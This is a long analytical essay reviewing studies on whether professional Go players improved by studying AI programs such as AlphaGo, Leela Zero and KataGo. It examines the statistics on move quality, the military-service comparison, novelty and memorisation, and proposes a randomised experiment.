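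The equation has no term for age or experience, even though young professionals improve every year without help from a computer. This is less of a problem than it seems, because such improvement should also have lowered the losses in 2014 and 2015, and no drop is visible in those years.

The choice of 50 moves is more questionable. Shin and colleagues chose that cut-off after seeing that the losses fell only within those moves. If chance exaggerated part of the fall after Leela Zero, choosing the moves with the largest fall would have kept that exaggeration in the result. They did not choose the cut-off to fit any fall in AlphaGo's period. Each point on the curves is an average over thousands of moves, so the distortion is probably small, but it favours the paper's conclusion.

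Professionals lose the most ground around their 31st to 60th moves, so a stronger player should have the most to teach them in the middle of the game. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may benefit from studying this stage more, or that they may have studied it without success because middle-game positions are too complex and varied for lessons from one game to carry over to the next. We can't tell which explanation is right from the data, since nobody recorded what the professionals studied. If the second is right, access to win rates and lines of play helped players only in the part of the game where positions resemble each other.

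### The players who were in the army

Other changes in Korean Go after October 2017 could have produced the same fall in losses, so Shin and colleagues looked at professionals who couldn't use the new programs because they were in the army.

South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Most Go professionals in service were confined to a base, with a short leave every other month. They could enter at most one tournament a month, so they still had a record of official games, but they had neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with Leela Zero. Shin and colleagues used official service records to identify players who had been without access for at least six months, and compared them with professionals who weren't serving when the programs appeared.

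The players in service did not improve. The 2021 paper fits the same equation to each group, and for those in service every monthly term except April 2018 is indistinguishable from zero. This makes two other explanations for the remaining players' improvement unlikely. If Leela Zero had just rated the style of 2019 higher than the style of 2015, or if longer thinking times had made everyone more careful, the players in service should have appeared to improve as well.

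A flat trend in a small group is weak evidence when taken alone, because a few players with one game a month give very noisy averages. Neither paper says how many players were in service. What we need is a direct comparison of the two groups, and the 2020 paper provides one, called a difference-in-differences estimate:

loss(i, t) = player(i) + month(t) + β × access(i) × after(t) + error(i, t)

*Access* is 1 for players who weren't in service, and *after* is 1 for months after the programs appeared. β is the change in average loss among players with access minus the change among players in service, so a negative β means that players with access improved more. In an invented example, if the average loss fell from 3.0 to 2.6 points among players with access and from 3.0 to 2.9 among players in service, β would be −0.4 minus −0.1, or −0.3.

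Shin and colleagues estimated β three times, with a different definition of "after" each time. The intervals in the table are calculated from the standard errors of these estimates.

| Months that count as "after" | β (points per move) | Standard error | 95% interval | Player-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 (moves only) | −0.076 | 0.133 | −0.34 to +0.18 | 3,026 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 (analysis) | −0.278 | 0.094 | −0.46 to −0.09 | 3,435 |
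| March 2016 to March 2020 (both) | −0.157 | 0.099 | −0.35 to +0.04 | 4,887 |

After Leela Zero, players with access lost 0.278 fewer points of win rate per move than we would expect from the players in service, and chance would rarely produce a difference this large. Over 50 moves, it adds up to about 14 points. The per-move difference is also more than half the gap between winners and losers in the earlier check, although that check covered a longer part of the game.

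After AlphaGo, the estimated improvement was only 0.076 points, with an interval that includes zero but extends to an improvement of 0.34 points. Shin and colleagues conclude that players got better only once they could see a program's strategy and evaluations, but these figures don't rule out that AlphaGo's moves taught professionals just as much as Leela Zero's analysis did.

To show that players learned more from the analysis, we would have to test the difference between the two estimates, which is 0.20 points. If the estimates were independent, the standard error would be √(0.133² + 0.094²), or 0.16, and a difference of 0.20 would not be statistically significant. The two estimates probably share the months before AlphaGo, which should make the true standard error somewhat smaller. Neither paper reports this test, although the comparison of moves with reasoning depends on it. The month-by-month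 trend among players with access is better evidence. It stayed level for nineteen months and then fell. That trend is more precise because it doesn't depend on the players in service, but for the same reason it has no comparison group.

Comparing players in military service with other professionals is also a poorer test of AlphaGo's effect than of Leela Zero's. A soldier can't run Leela Zero in a barracks, but he can replay AlphaGo's games from a printed record. If some did, both groups had seen the moves, and the comparison would understate how much players learned from them. Shin and colleagues count the players in service as cut off from both programs. It is plausible that these players missed the hours other professionals spent discussing AlphaGo, but less plausible that they had no access to its games.

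Service may also harm a player's game by itself, for instance by leaving him less time to practise. The 2020 paper tests this on players who served in 2015, before any program was available. Shin and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.081 points, with a standard error of 0.090, and concluded that service itself was not the explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to +0.26 and the paper doesn't state which sign would mean that service made players worse. If a positive number means worse play, service alone could account for most of the 0.278 points.

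On the other hand, the estimate for Leela Zero could be too low. Military service lasts at most two years and the study's last period lasts 29 months, so anyone who was in the army when Leela Zero came out had left before March 2020 and could then study with it. It is unclear from the papers how games played after a player's discharge were classified. If they were kept in the group without access, the true effect of the analysis was larger than 0.278.

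### What Shin and colleagues concluded

Shin and colleagues made more careful claims over time. In the first version of their preprint, they claimed to show that people "do not adapt their high-stake decisions to AI until they understand it". In the later preprint, they recommend that AI meant to improve human decisions should produce outputs people can understand rather than ones they have to memorize. Neither statement follows from the data, because a lower win-rate loss doesn't show whether a player has understood a move or memorized it. Shin et al. (2023) used 15 March 2016 as the single date for the arrival of superhuman AI, so that study can't separate the effect of moves from the effect of analysis.

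In their 2021 paper, Shin and colleagues connect their result to constructivism, a theory that people learn by building knowledge themselves rather than simply receiving it. They write that seeing AI's actions alone "may not bring a meaningful improvement" in human decisions, while seeing its reasoning processes "does seem to" improve them. They say the results suggest that people can learn from AI even in a domain as complex as Go if they can see those processes, and that people "may find it difficult" to learn from it otherwise.

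## Other explanations for the improvement in Go

From October 2017, Leela Zero showed professionals its win rates and lines of play. It also let them generate as many strong games as they liked, ask about any position, and have every move of their own games graded. Any of these other uses could have made them better players, even if they learned nothing from the program's reasoning.

### A larger study with an earlier date

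Choi and colleagues looked for the improvement in a wider group of players. They studied 24,973 major games played between 2015 and 2019 by 1,241 professionals from China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and elsewhere. They used Leela Zero to grade the first thirty moves of each game, 749,190 in all.

They date the change to February 2017, eight months before Leela Zero. In that month its predecessor, Leela, received an update with a neural network of AlphaGo's kind, and Choi and colleagues describe it as the first public program to surpass the best human player. Their main equation is

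quality(i, g) = player(i) + opponent(i, g) + β × after(g) + error(i, g)

where *quality* is the Move Quality of player *i* in game *g*, and *after* is 1 for games in the quarters after February 2017 and 0 for earlier ones. The opponent term allows for the harder problems that stronger opponents set. The estimate of β was 0.756 points, with a standard error of 0.017. Professionals had been losing an average of 2.47 points per move, so their losses fell by 30.5%.

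The study also fits one straight line up to February 2017 and another from then on, because a single before-and-after figure doesn't show when the improvement happened. Quality rose by 0.007 points a quarter along the first line, and 0.116 points a quarter faster along the second. The equation puts players 0.15 points above the earlier trend in the second quarter of 2017, 0.39 points above it in the quarter when Leela Zero came out, and 1.31 points above it at the end of 2019. Most of the improvement therefore came when players had both programs. We can't tell from the equation which program started the improvement, because the equation allows only one change of slope, in February 2017.

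Professionals in several countries hardly improved in the eleven months between AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol and February 2017, which does support Shin and colleagues on one point.

### Who improved most

Nobody recorded how much each professional used AI programs, so Choi and colleagues compared groups that probably used them to different degrees. They expected players below the median age of about 27 to adopt the programs more readily, and these players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. The improvement was largest in games between two younger players.

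*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that Chinese and South Korean professionals improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese ones. Both gaps nearly disappeared when the researchers randomly shuffled players between groups. The researchers also estimated each gap quarter by quarter, relative to the first quarter of 2017.

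| Quarter | Younger players' extra improvement | Chinese and Korean players' extra improvement |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2017 | 0.195 | 0.142 |
| July–September 2017 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| October–December 2017 | 0.105 | 0.016 |
| January–March 2018 | 0.288 | 0.251 |
| April–June 2018 | 0.208 | 0.314 |
| July–September 2018 | 0.352 | 0.309 |
| October–December 2018 | 0.304 | 0.329 |
| 2019 | 0.252 | 0.230 |

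Single quarters are noisy, with standard errors between 0.04 and 0.07, but there is a fairly clear increase in the gaps, from an average of about 0.1 points in the last three quarters of 2017 to about 0.3 points in 2018. This timing fits Leela Zero as the cause better than Leela, which may have been too weak to teach professionals much. The 2021 paper's chart of ratings includes Crazy Stone and four versions of AlphaGo but not Leela, so its claim that Leela surpassed the best humans is hard to check.

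The comparison between countries also doesn't show which Go program players learned from, or how. Choi and colleagues infer that Japanese players had less exposure to Go programs partly from Google searches for "AlphaGo", which scored 4 in Japan, 92 in South Korea and 100 in China. They add that no AlphaGo match took place in Japan, and that an expert told them the Japanese consider Go an art form. Most of this is evidence of interest in AlphaGo, whose reasoning players mostly couldn't see, so the comparison suggests only that players improved more where people cared about AI.

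Players at every level improved. The top tenth reduced their losses by up to 44.8%, and the bottom fifth by up to 49.3%. The chess computers of the 1980s, by contrast, helped only players weaker than the machine. The same principle may apply to Go, since every professional was weaker than the AI by 2018.

### What players had from AlphaGo

Shin and colleagues treat AlphaGo as a source of moves and Leela Zero as a source of analysis, but a dated list shows that the two kinds of material overlapped in time.

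| Date | What players received | What it showed them |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Five games against Lee Sedol | Moves |
| 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017 | Sixty online games under the name "Master" | Moves |
| February 2017 | Update to Leela | Candidate moves and win rates |
| By April 2017 | A DeepMind post on AlphaGo's strategies | Comments in words |
| 23 to 27 May 2017 | Three games against Ke Jie, one against a team of five professionals, and one in which two professionals each had AlphaGo as a partner | Moves |
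| 27 to 31 May 2017 | Fifty games of AlphaGo against itself | Moves |
| 25 October 2017 | Leela Zero | Candidate moves, win rates and lines for any position |
| 11 December 2017 | AlphaGo Teach | AlphaGo's moves, win rates and lines for common openings |

For more than nine months after the match with Lee Sedol, players had only five of AlphaGo's games to study. If they learned nothing measurable in that time, it may be because they had so few games. Sixty more came out within a week, and Leela's update followed in February. Professionals had only a few weeks when they could study a fair number of AlphaGo's games but couldn't yet get analysis from a strong public program.

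AlphaGo's moves also came with some explanation. DeepMind's (2017) announcement of a five-day event with China's best players in Wuzhen referred readers to a post about AlphaGo's creative strategies. During the event, DeepMind (2017) showed some of the self-play games to a handful of top professionals, then released them to everyone at ten a day. The American Go Association (2017) reported a plan to study the Wuzhen match with Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and to share some of AlphaGo's own analysis. So people supplied at least some reasons during the "moves only" period, although few of those reasons could have come from the program itself.

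Some professionals were clearly using AlphaGo's moves before Leela Zero existed. Google's *AlphaGo's next move* describes how Ke Jie opened his first game at Wuzhen by claiming a corner at the 3-3 point, three lines in from each edge. Few human players did this so early in a game, but AlphaGo favoured it. Ke Jie lost, but he would probably have lost with any opening.

AlphaGo Teach, the last item in the table, instead makes the period after Leela Zero harder to interpret. According to SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017), it gave AlphaGo's analysis of the 6,000 most popular opening sequences from 231,000 human games. Yicai Global's *DeepMind unveils AlphaGo Teach to inspire players to explore ancient game* quotes Fan Hui, a European champion who had worked with the program, as saying that AlphaGo Teach held over 370,000 moves with a win rate for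 each. GamesBeat's *AlphaGo Teach coaches people to play Go like Google DeepMind’s AI* reports that users could also try different lines and see how AlphaGo would have continued by itself. A strong amateur in the forum thread *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)* believed that the tool was already affecting professional tournaments.

We can't say how much this tool and Leela Zero each contributed to the jump in early 2018, because the tool came out less than seven weeks after Leela Zero and the jump falls in the first full quarter after both releases. Had they been further apart, the tool would have made an excellent test, since it showed AlphaGo's evaluations but covered only openings, so players couldn't use it to review whole games of their own.

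### What else arrived with the analysis

At least five other things could explain why professionals improved when they did. Each would lead us to expect different results than if seeing the program's reasoning were the cause.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| More material | Players learn just as much from the program's bare moves if they see enough of them |
| Freedom to ask | Players learn more when they choose the positions, even if the program answers only with a move |
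| Feedback on one's own mistakes | Players learn from a grade on each of their moves, even without lines of play |
| Slow spread of AlphaGo's ideas | Players would have improved at about the same time without Leela Zero |
| The judge is also the teacher | The improvement shrinks under a different judge, and players don't win more often |

The feedback explanation overlaps with the exposed-reasoning explanation, because a grade is based on the program's win rates and so gives the player more information than the move alone. If feedback explains the improvement, Shin and colleagues are right that players needed more than AlphaGo's moves. But players may have needed only a number, rather than access to the program's reasoning.

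Players may also have improved because they had more games to study. They had about 120 AlphaGo games but could make thousands with Leela Zero. Choi and colleagues point out in the 2021 version of their paper that someone who plays a hundred games with a program sees similar opening moves a hundred times but each later situation only once. If players learned through repetition, their improvement should be greatest in the opening and fade quickly after it.

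Younger players' extra improvement fades over the course of a game, though not as quickly as one might expect. It averaged 0.209 points over the first thirty moves and 0.156 over the first 120. By subtraction, it was still about 0.12 points from the 91st move to the 120th. By then, a game has almost certainly left any sequence the player has seen before, so repeating whole positions can't directly explain the improvement, although a better opening may also lead to easier positions later. Seeing many examples could still have improved players' general sense of good moves.

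**Freedom to ask.** Players may have learned more from Leela Zero simply because they could choose which positions to study.

Choi and colleagues come closest to testing this with Crazy Stone. They looked at a 2015 release of the program, which dates from about 2006, and found no improvement in professionals' moves afterwards. They conclude that more frequent training sessions can't explain the later gains. That conclusion is too strong, because Crazy Stone was much weaker than the professionals. Its rating was just under 2,000 and the best professionals' about 3,800, a gap at which the Elo formula gives the program one win in roughly 30,000 games. Few professionals would have wanted to train with it or ask it anything. The result shows that having some program to play with isn't enough. It doesn't show whether questioning a strong one helps. The data also begin in January 2015, which leaves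 only a short period before the release for comparison.

Players may have improved by using AI to find their own mistakes. If they learned mainly this way, their worst moves should account for most of the improvement. Choi and colleagues count a move as an error if it leaves the player's win rate at least ten percentage points lower than after the player's previous move. The number of errors fell by 33.7%, and the largest drop in win rate in a game, the "critical mistake", shrank by 21.9%. They conclude that players improved mainly by making fewer errors and less severe critical mistakes.

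Most of the improvement came from playing many moves slightly better, not just from cutting out blunders. The averages are so low that they must refer to opening moves, where professionals rarely make large errors. The percentages imply that such errors fell from about one in six games to one in nine. The critical mistake shrank by 1.43 points, while a player's total loss over the first fifteen moves fell by 15 × 0.756, or 11.3 points, so a smaller critical mistake accounts for only about an eighth of the improvement. Leela Zero grades small mistakes too, so feedback may still be the cause.

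**AlphaGo's ideas may have spread slowly.** Professionals needed time to copy its moves, lose with them, work out what they were for and learn to play them well. If this took about a year after the sixty online games, or eight months after the self-play games, the improvement would have come in early 2018 anyway.

But Chinese and Korean players, who showed the most interest in AlphaGo, did not pull ahead of the Japanese during 2016, though they had only five new AlphaGo games for most of that year. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, offer evidence that players' style changed early. They measured "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026, which is how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another. To do this, they had KataGo estimate how an extra stone would change the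 ownership of each part of the board. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016 to 2019, and then settled at a high level. They note that this matches an earlier finding that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo.

So professionals may have changed their style first and become good at it later. We would expect this if AlphaGo's ideas spread slowly, but also if players tried the ideas in 2016 and needed Leela Zero to find out which worked. The study measures style rather than quality, and its peak includes years before and after Leela Zero's release. The rise from 2008 also shows that professional Go was already changing before any program could teach it.

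**The judge is also the teacher.** Better scores could mean only that players had picked up Leela Zero's habits.

Wins and losses provide a check that doesn't depend on any program. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Young players often get stronger and older ones weaker over such a period, whatever they study. After allowing for rankings and lasting differences between players, Choi and colleagues put the younger players' gain at 2.4 percentage points. The whole improvement is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the grading. The 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which graded moves with KataGo, also found that they improved, but it treats 2016 and 2017 as one event and so can't establish the timing. KataGo and Leela Zero may share some mistakes, since both follow AlphaZero's design.

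### Why players in the army can't settle it

Professionals in military service did not improve after Leela Zero's release, and Shin and colleagues use this to rule out changes that affected everyone. It is good evidence that the other players improved because of something the soldiers lacked, but every explanation in the table predicts that the soldiers would fall behind, because they lacked nearly everything it lists. They couldn't see win rates and lines, generate games, ask questions or have a program grade their play. They also missed many of the conversations through which new ideas spread, and they had no chance to pick up Leela Zero's habits.

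To separate the explanations, we would need soldiers who missed some of these things and not others, and no one seems to have studied such a group. For example, some soldiers might have received a weekly printout of Leela Zero's best moves for positions from recent games, without win rates or lines. If they had kept up with the players outside the military, the win rates and lines would have been unnecessary.

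If one group improved significantly and another didn't, that doesn't show that the first improved more. Suppose (with invented numbers) that players outside the army improved by 0.30 points with a standard error of 0.10, and soldiers improved by 0.20 points with a standard error of 0.15. Only the first improvement is statistically significant. But the difference between the two is 0.10 points, with a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.15²), or 0.18, so we have no good evidence that the groups differ.

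Shin and colleagues avoid this mistake when they directly compare soldiers with other players, but not when they compare the effects of AlphaGo and Leela Zero. The same caution applies to the contrast between Leela and Crazy Stone.

### What players say they learned from

Shin Jin-seo gives the clearest account from a top player, in two interviews that Choi and colleagues quote. In one, he described how programs give players feedback. Professionals used to replay a game together and argue about which move was the mistake, but he said programs had made this discussion "almost meaningless". A move that lowers the win rate from 60% to 40% is an error, and one that lowers it from 80% to 20% is a critical mistake. In the other interview, he mentioned looking at the program's suggested moves, reviewing other positions, and predicting what opponents would play early in the game.

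He doesn't say in these passages that the program helped him understand why a move was bad. That fits Choi and colleagues' remark that AI does not yet explain its evaluations, although Shin and colleagues say that much the same display shows the program's reasoning. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters to anyone designing a teaching tool, because if Choi and colleagues are right, accurate evaluations may account for most of the improvement. One player's account can't settle this, even if he is the best in the world, because people are often wrong about what made them improve.

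The essayist Henrik Karlsson accepts that the improvement came with Leela Zero but doubts that seeing its reasoning was the cause. When he read Reddit discussions among Go players who used Lizzie, which displays that reasoning, he got the impression that they didn't look at it much and used Lizzie to find the moves where their win rate suddenly dropped. He knows that the theory of cognitive apprenticeship favours the other explanation. According to that theory, people learn well by watching and imitating, so they struggle with skills that happen inside someone's head, and a display like Lizzie helps by making the thinking visible.

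Karlsson suggests that an open program helped by letting people see huge numbers of examples of strong play. He thinks reasoning may even have held players back, because people prefer moves they can justify with a simple rule, and a program doesn't need one. He draws a parallel with chess, where he says the new generation of grandmasters reached that level largely by playing speed chess for ten or more hours a day.

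A strong amateur replied that Reddit is a poor guide to professionals because most posters there are beginners or casual players. He recommended watching Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, who explores variations in depth and relates them to similar positions he knows. He also described how a player can use the program's line of play to work out the reason for a move. For example, the program recommends move X, which seems to lose to the reply Y, but in the program's line the opponent gives something up by playing Z instead. The player enters Y himself and sees that it fails because of one particular stone, so he knows what to look for the next time he considers X.

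Players can't do this with AlphaGo's game records. But the player in this example needed to be able to ask questions as well as see the line, because the line alone left him puzzled about Y. The amateur pointed out that the player also had to be strong enough to judge the answer. The amateur saw no real conflict with Karlsson's view, since such lines could be the examples that train a player's sense of pattern.

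A reader who plays chess asked for a source for the claim about speed chess, saying that every titled player he had heard on the subject recommended slower games. Neither side measured how professionals used their programs, so the discussion gives us better hypotheses but doesn't settle the question.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate most of these explanations by randomly assigning players to different displays of the same program. All players would study for the same number of hours and always choose their own move before seeing the program's response. Players in the first group could ask about any position. Each player in the other groups would have a partner in the first group and study the positions that partner had chosen, so that everyone started from equally interesting material.

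| Group | Positions | What the program shows |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | The partner's | Its best move |
| Many moves | The partner's, and as many more as the time allows | Its best move |
| Marks | The partner's | Its best move and the player's win-rate loss |
| Analysis | The partner's | Win rates, candidate moves and lines of play |
| Free analysis | The player's own choice | The same analysis, for any position he enters |

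If the Analysis group learned no more than the Marks group, the lines of play would be unnecessary. If the Many moves group learned as much as the Analysis group, Karlsson would be right that many examples are enough. If the Free analysis group learned more than the Analysis group, that would show that it helps players to ask their own questions. And if players who saw only the moves learned as much as everyone else, seeing the reasoning would have added nothing.

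The test should take place at least a month after training, in games played without help, and should include middle-game positions that nobody had studied. A program of a different design should grade the moves. Players should also face the same opponents before and after training, so that the results don't depend only on a program's evaluations.

Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. In Choi and colleagues' data, a player's average over fifteen moves varies by about 1 point from game to game. If each player plays twenty test games before training and twenty after, the standard error of a player's improvement is √(2/20), or about 0.32 points. With forty players in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 0.32 × √(2/40), or 0.07 points. An experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 0.2 points, about the gap between the estimates for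 AlphaGo and Leela Zero, roughly four times in five. Five groups would require 200 players, and more if some people learn much faster than others.

Go professionals have all studied with AI programs since 2017, so researchers can no longer recruit professionals who are new to them. They could still use professionals in an experiment if they changed the game, for instance by using a larger board and training a new program for it. The players would bring their skill at Go but would not yet have seen any program's moves or reasoning for the new version.

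## Whether Go players copied the program or understood it

A professional who plays better after years of study with a program may have memorised good moves or learned to judge positions better. We can tell which only from his play in positions he has never seen, where better judgement still helps him but memorised moves don't.

Shin and colleagues (2023) looked for this difference in 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. They can't separate the effect of AlphaGo's moves from that of Leela Zero's analysis, and they don't repeat their earlier claim about the value of seeing a program's reasoning.

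### New moves and better moves

Shin and colleagues first measured how early each game departed from all older games. A game's *novel move* is the first move at which its sequence of moves from the start matches no older game. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game whose novel move is Move 10 scores 50, and one whose novel move is Move 6 scores 54. The index tends to fall over the years because each game leaves fewer new sequences to play, but it jumped after 2016 and 2017.

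To connect novelty with quality, they fitted this equation to all the moves:

quality = player + move number + β₁ × after + β₂ × novel + β₃ × after × novel + error

*After* is 1 for moves from the AI period, and *novel* is 1 for the novel move of each game. β₃ is how much more novel moves improved than other moves, estimated at 0.515 points of win rate. The table adds up the three estimates, taking an ordinary move before AI as zero.

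| | Before AI | After AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |

Before AI, the move that departed from known sequences of play was about 0.6 points worse than other moves at the same stage of the game, but afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse.

The paper's title says that AI can improve human decisions "by increasing novelty", but these figures give that idea little support. Only about one move in sixty is novel, so the extra 0.515 points add less than 0.01 to an average improvement of about 0.61. Nearly all of the improvement came from moves not classified as novel. Novelty may still have helped indirectly, for instance by leading to positions that players handle better, but the equation doesn't measure that.

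TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the study's data suggest AI had a minimal effect on human performance. The improvement is small per move, at 0.6 points of win rate, but it adds up to about 18 points over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60, which is hard to call minimal. The objection is stronger for the rest of the game, which the study doesn't cover.

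### The tests of memorisation

Could players have produced these results from memory? Shin and colleagues ran several tests.

About 40% of the moves in the data matched KataGo's first choice. Shin and colleagues removed these moves and found a similar rise in quality among the rest, so players didn't improve only by memorising the program's first choices and playing them more often.

But a player who remembers the second-best move on the screen has still copied it. Excluding moves that match KataGo's also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a player differs from KataGo on six moves, which lose 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 points, a median of 2.5. He then memorises KataGo's move for the position where he lost 7. That move is now excluded, and the median of the other five is 2. His differing moves seem to have improved, although he plays those five exactly as before.

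The next test uses the stage of the game. More than half of all novel moves come before Move 10, and by Move 21 the sequence is new in 99% of games. Nobody can have memorised the best move for a whole-board position that has never occurred. Yet quality rose for Moves 21 to 50 as well as for the first twenty. This is the most convincing of the tests, because it rules out memorised whole-board openings as the main cause. (Shin and colleagues examined Moves 51 to 60 too, but they don't include them among the moves that improved.)

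Players might also have memorised long sequences in which both sides follow the program. Such a sequence is useless once the opponent plays something else, so Shin and colleagues looked at the move a player makes right after the opponent departs from the program's choice. These replies had improved too, which players couldn't have achieved by memorising those sequences alone.

A player who had also learned the answers to common mistakes could have done so. Leela Zero makes those answers easy to learn, because a player can enter a mistake and see the reply. Many of these departures must also come very early. If each move matched the program 40% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.4% of games would follow it for six moves in a row. The true figure is probably higher, since the first moves are the easiest to get right. Still, this test partly measures replies in the first few moves,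 which are the easiest to prepare.

The remaining tests concern novelty. When a player copies a new move from a program, the index counts it as the player's own. Shin and colleagues therefore dropped the novel moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the index still jumped. They also had a program play itself, added 600,000 of its moves to the records as if they had been played just before superhuman AI arrived, and recalculated which human moves were new. The trend hardly changed.

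This shows that players weren't simply reproducing those machine games. But if each game supplied 60 moves, there were only 10,000 machine games, compared with nearly 100,000 human games in the data. Games diverge so quickly that a player could have copied an opening from their own sessions with Leela Zero that might well be missing from the inserted games.

Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation "cannot be the sole explanation" for the improvement. That is right, and suitably modest.

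### Old patterns in new positions

All of these tests treat memory as recall of a whole-board sequence or of the best move in a whole-board position. But Go players mostly memorise *joseki*, standard sequences that settle only one corner and that a player can use whatever the rest of the board looks like. A game can therefore differ from every previous game by Move 10 even though every corner is familiar.

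Shin Jin-seo's second handicap game against KataGo in July 2026 is an extreme case of memorising a program's moves. They played an unusually long joseki (a standard corner sequence) that Go players have studied since AlphaGo. According to International Business Times, it took 53 moves and about five minutes, and it settled a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Shin Jin-seo made no error in it. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in an interview in *go lives*, that he had memorised all the answers from KataGo beforehand. But the game began with two extra stones, so a database of ordinary professional games would have classed it as new almost from the start. In their study, Shin and colleagues call memorising best moves after Move 20 practically impossible. That is true for the whole board, but Shin Jin-seo did it for one corner.

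In the same game Shin also made a decision he can't have memorised. By Move 102 he could connect his stones and wait, or cut a large white group in two and fight. KataGo calculated that fighting lowered his chance of winning, and he had promised before the match to avoid it. He saw that he had enough time on his clock, cut the group, and won by 4.5 points.

The other two games don't settle how much he depends on memory. He lost the first after meeting an unfamiliar move at the start, but he won the third by 11.5 points even though KataGo again opened differently. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that his chance of winning never fell below 95%. Morse mentions, as another sign of independent judgement, that in commentaries on his own games Shin sometimes points to KataGo's recommended move and says he believes it is an error.

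A player can also adopt a habit from the program, such as AlphaGo's early invasion of corners at the 3-3 point. Someone who learned only that this invasion is usually fine would choose better moves even in positions nobody had seen before, and so could pass all the memorisation tests without knowing why the invasion works.

Players may abandon good habits they don't understand. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, the quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly during the 1980s and then fallen back. Shin and colleagues speculate that players found better openings but gave them up because they didn't appreciate how good the openings were.

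### More new games from fewer patterns

While professionals were leaving known sequences earlier, their openings were becoming more alike. MIT FutureTech's *Standing on the Shoulders of AI* (2023) summarises a study in which Choi, Kang, Kim and Kim analysed every move of 69,974 professional games from 2003 to 2021. After strong programs became available in 2017, professionals changed how they made their first move in each quarter of the board and how they first invaded it. They also adopted different standard patterns, which the study defines as the first eight alternating moves, but their choices overall became more concentrated and less diverse.

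This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because a few patterns can produce a great many games. Suppose players use the same eight-move pattern in all four corners and switch corners only after a move and its reply. They can still play those 32 moves in about 63 million orders, and the Novelty Index counts each order as a different sequence. Morse says players learned something like this from AI, that they can stop any pattern partway and play elsewhere, depending on the rest of the board. Knowing when to stop takes judgement, even if the player memorised the pattern.

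Players mostly talk about how uniform play has become. Michelle Kim interviewed several for a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article, which Griffin (2026) reproduces in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. Many told her the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to the program's suggestions. Over whole games, though, even Shin Jin-seo matches the program on only 37.5% of his moves. Ke Jie complained in 2021 that watching the same openings again and again was "very tiring and painful".

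The gains are also largest where memorised patterns help most. Shin and colleagues note that learning from AI seems concentrated in the first 60 moves of a game. If players had become better at judging positions in general, we would expect the gains to extend further into the middle game.

Professionals' middle game did change, at least in style. Cerioli and colleagues found more tension between different parts of the board after 2016, including in the middle game, where tension peaks. They also checked whether players had merely copied where programs put their stones. In tournaments between programs, moves land further from the previous move and touch enemy stones less often than in human games. Professionals now play slightly closer to the previous move and touch enemy stones slightly more often than they did before, so copying these simple habits can't explain the rise in tension.

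In Segye Ilbo's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* (2026), an official of the Korea Baduk Association offers a less flattering explanation than deeper learning. The official says players follow the program's line until they can no longer keep up, and that a fight often breaks out in the centre when they leave it. On this account, some of the extra tension appears where the players' understanding ends. The error rates Cerioli and colleagues report are consistent with this. In balanced positions, human errors become steadily more common through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

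If learning from a program takes understanding, the best players should benefit most. The study of the 69,974 games found a larger effect on highly skilled players, and the researchers' explanation is that AI doesn't give reasons, so players need enough knowledge to make sense of its moves. But this effect concerns new knowledge, meaning changes in what people play. In Choi and colleagues' separate study of move quality, the weakest professionals reduced their losses by about the same percentage as the strongest. They evidently gained a good deal without the skill supposedly needed, as we would expect if much of the gain came from copying.

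Kim likewise writes that AI has narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their openings. A commenter in Matovic's forum thread *Article* (2026) objected that top players probably have better memories and can learn more opening moves in the same time. If so, even a large gain among the best players wouldn't show that they understood more.

### How professionals study now

The official quoted in Segye Ilbo says that programs have completely changed how players study, and that even Sosohoe, a long-standing professional study group, has lost its basis. Many professionals now analyse their own games with KataGo. Some of its moves make sense to them, but many still do not.

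Shin Jin-seo opens KataGo every morning. He told Kim that he constantly thinks about why the program chose a move, and he rearranges the stones on the screen to find out. In the weeks before a match, he spends most of his waking hours doing this. Still, according to Griffin, neither he nor Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, understands all of the program's moves.

Kim Chae-young says she had to abandon what she had learned before, because the intuition she had built up over the years turned out to be wrong. She says learning from the program is less about reasoning about every move than "developing a gut feeling, an intuition."

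The gut feeling she describes differs from both copying and understanding in the usual sense. It applies to positions she has never seen, so it would improve her moves after Move 20 and her replies to unexpected play, as in the 2023 data. But she couldn't necessarily explain it to a student. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players can emulate the program's moves but haven't yet deduced the general principles behind them, because its reasoning is hidden from them. If Nam is right, professionals have improved their judgement without learning the reasons behind it.

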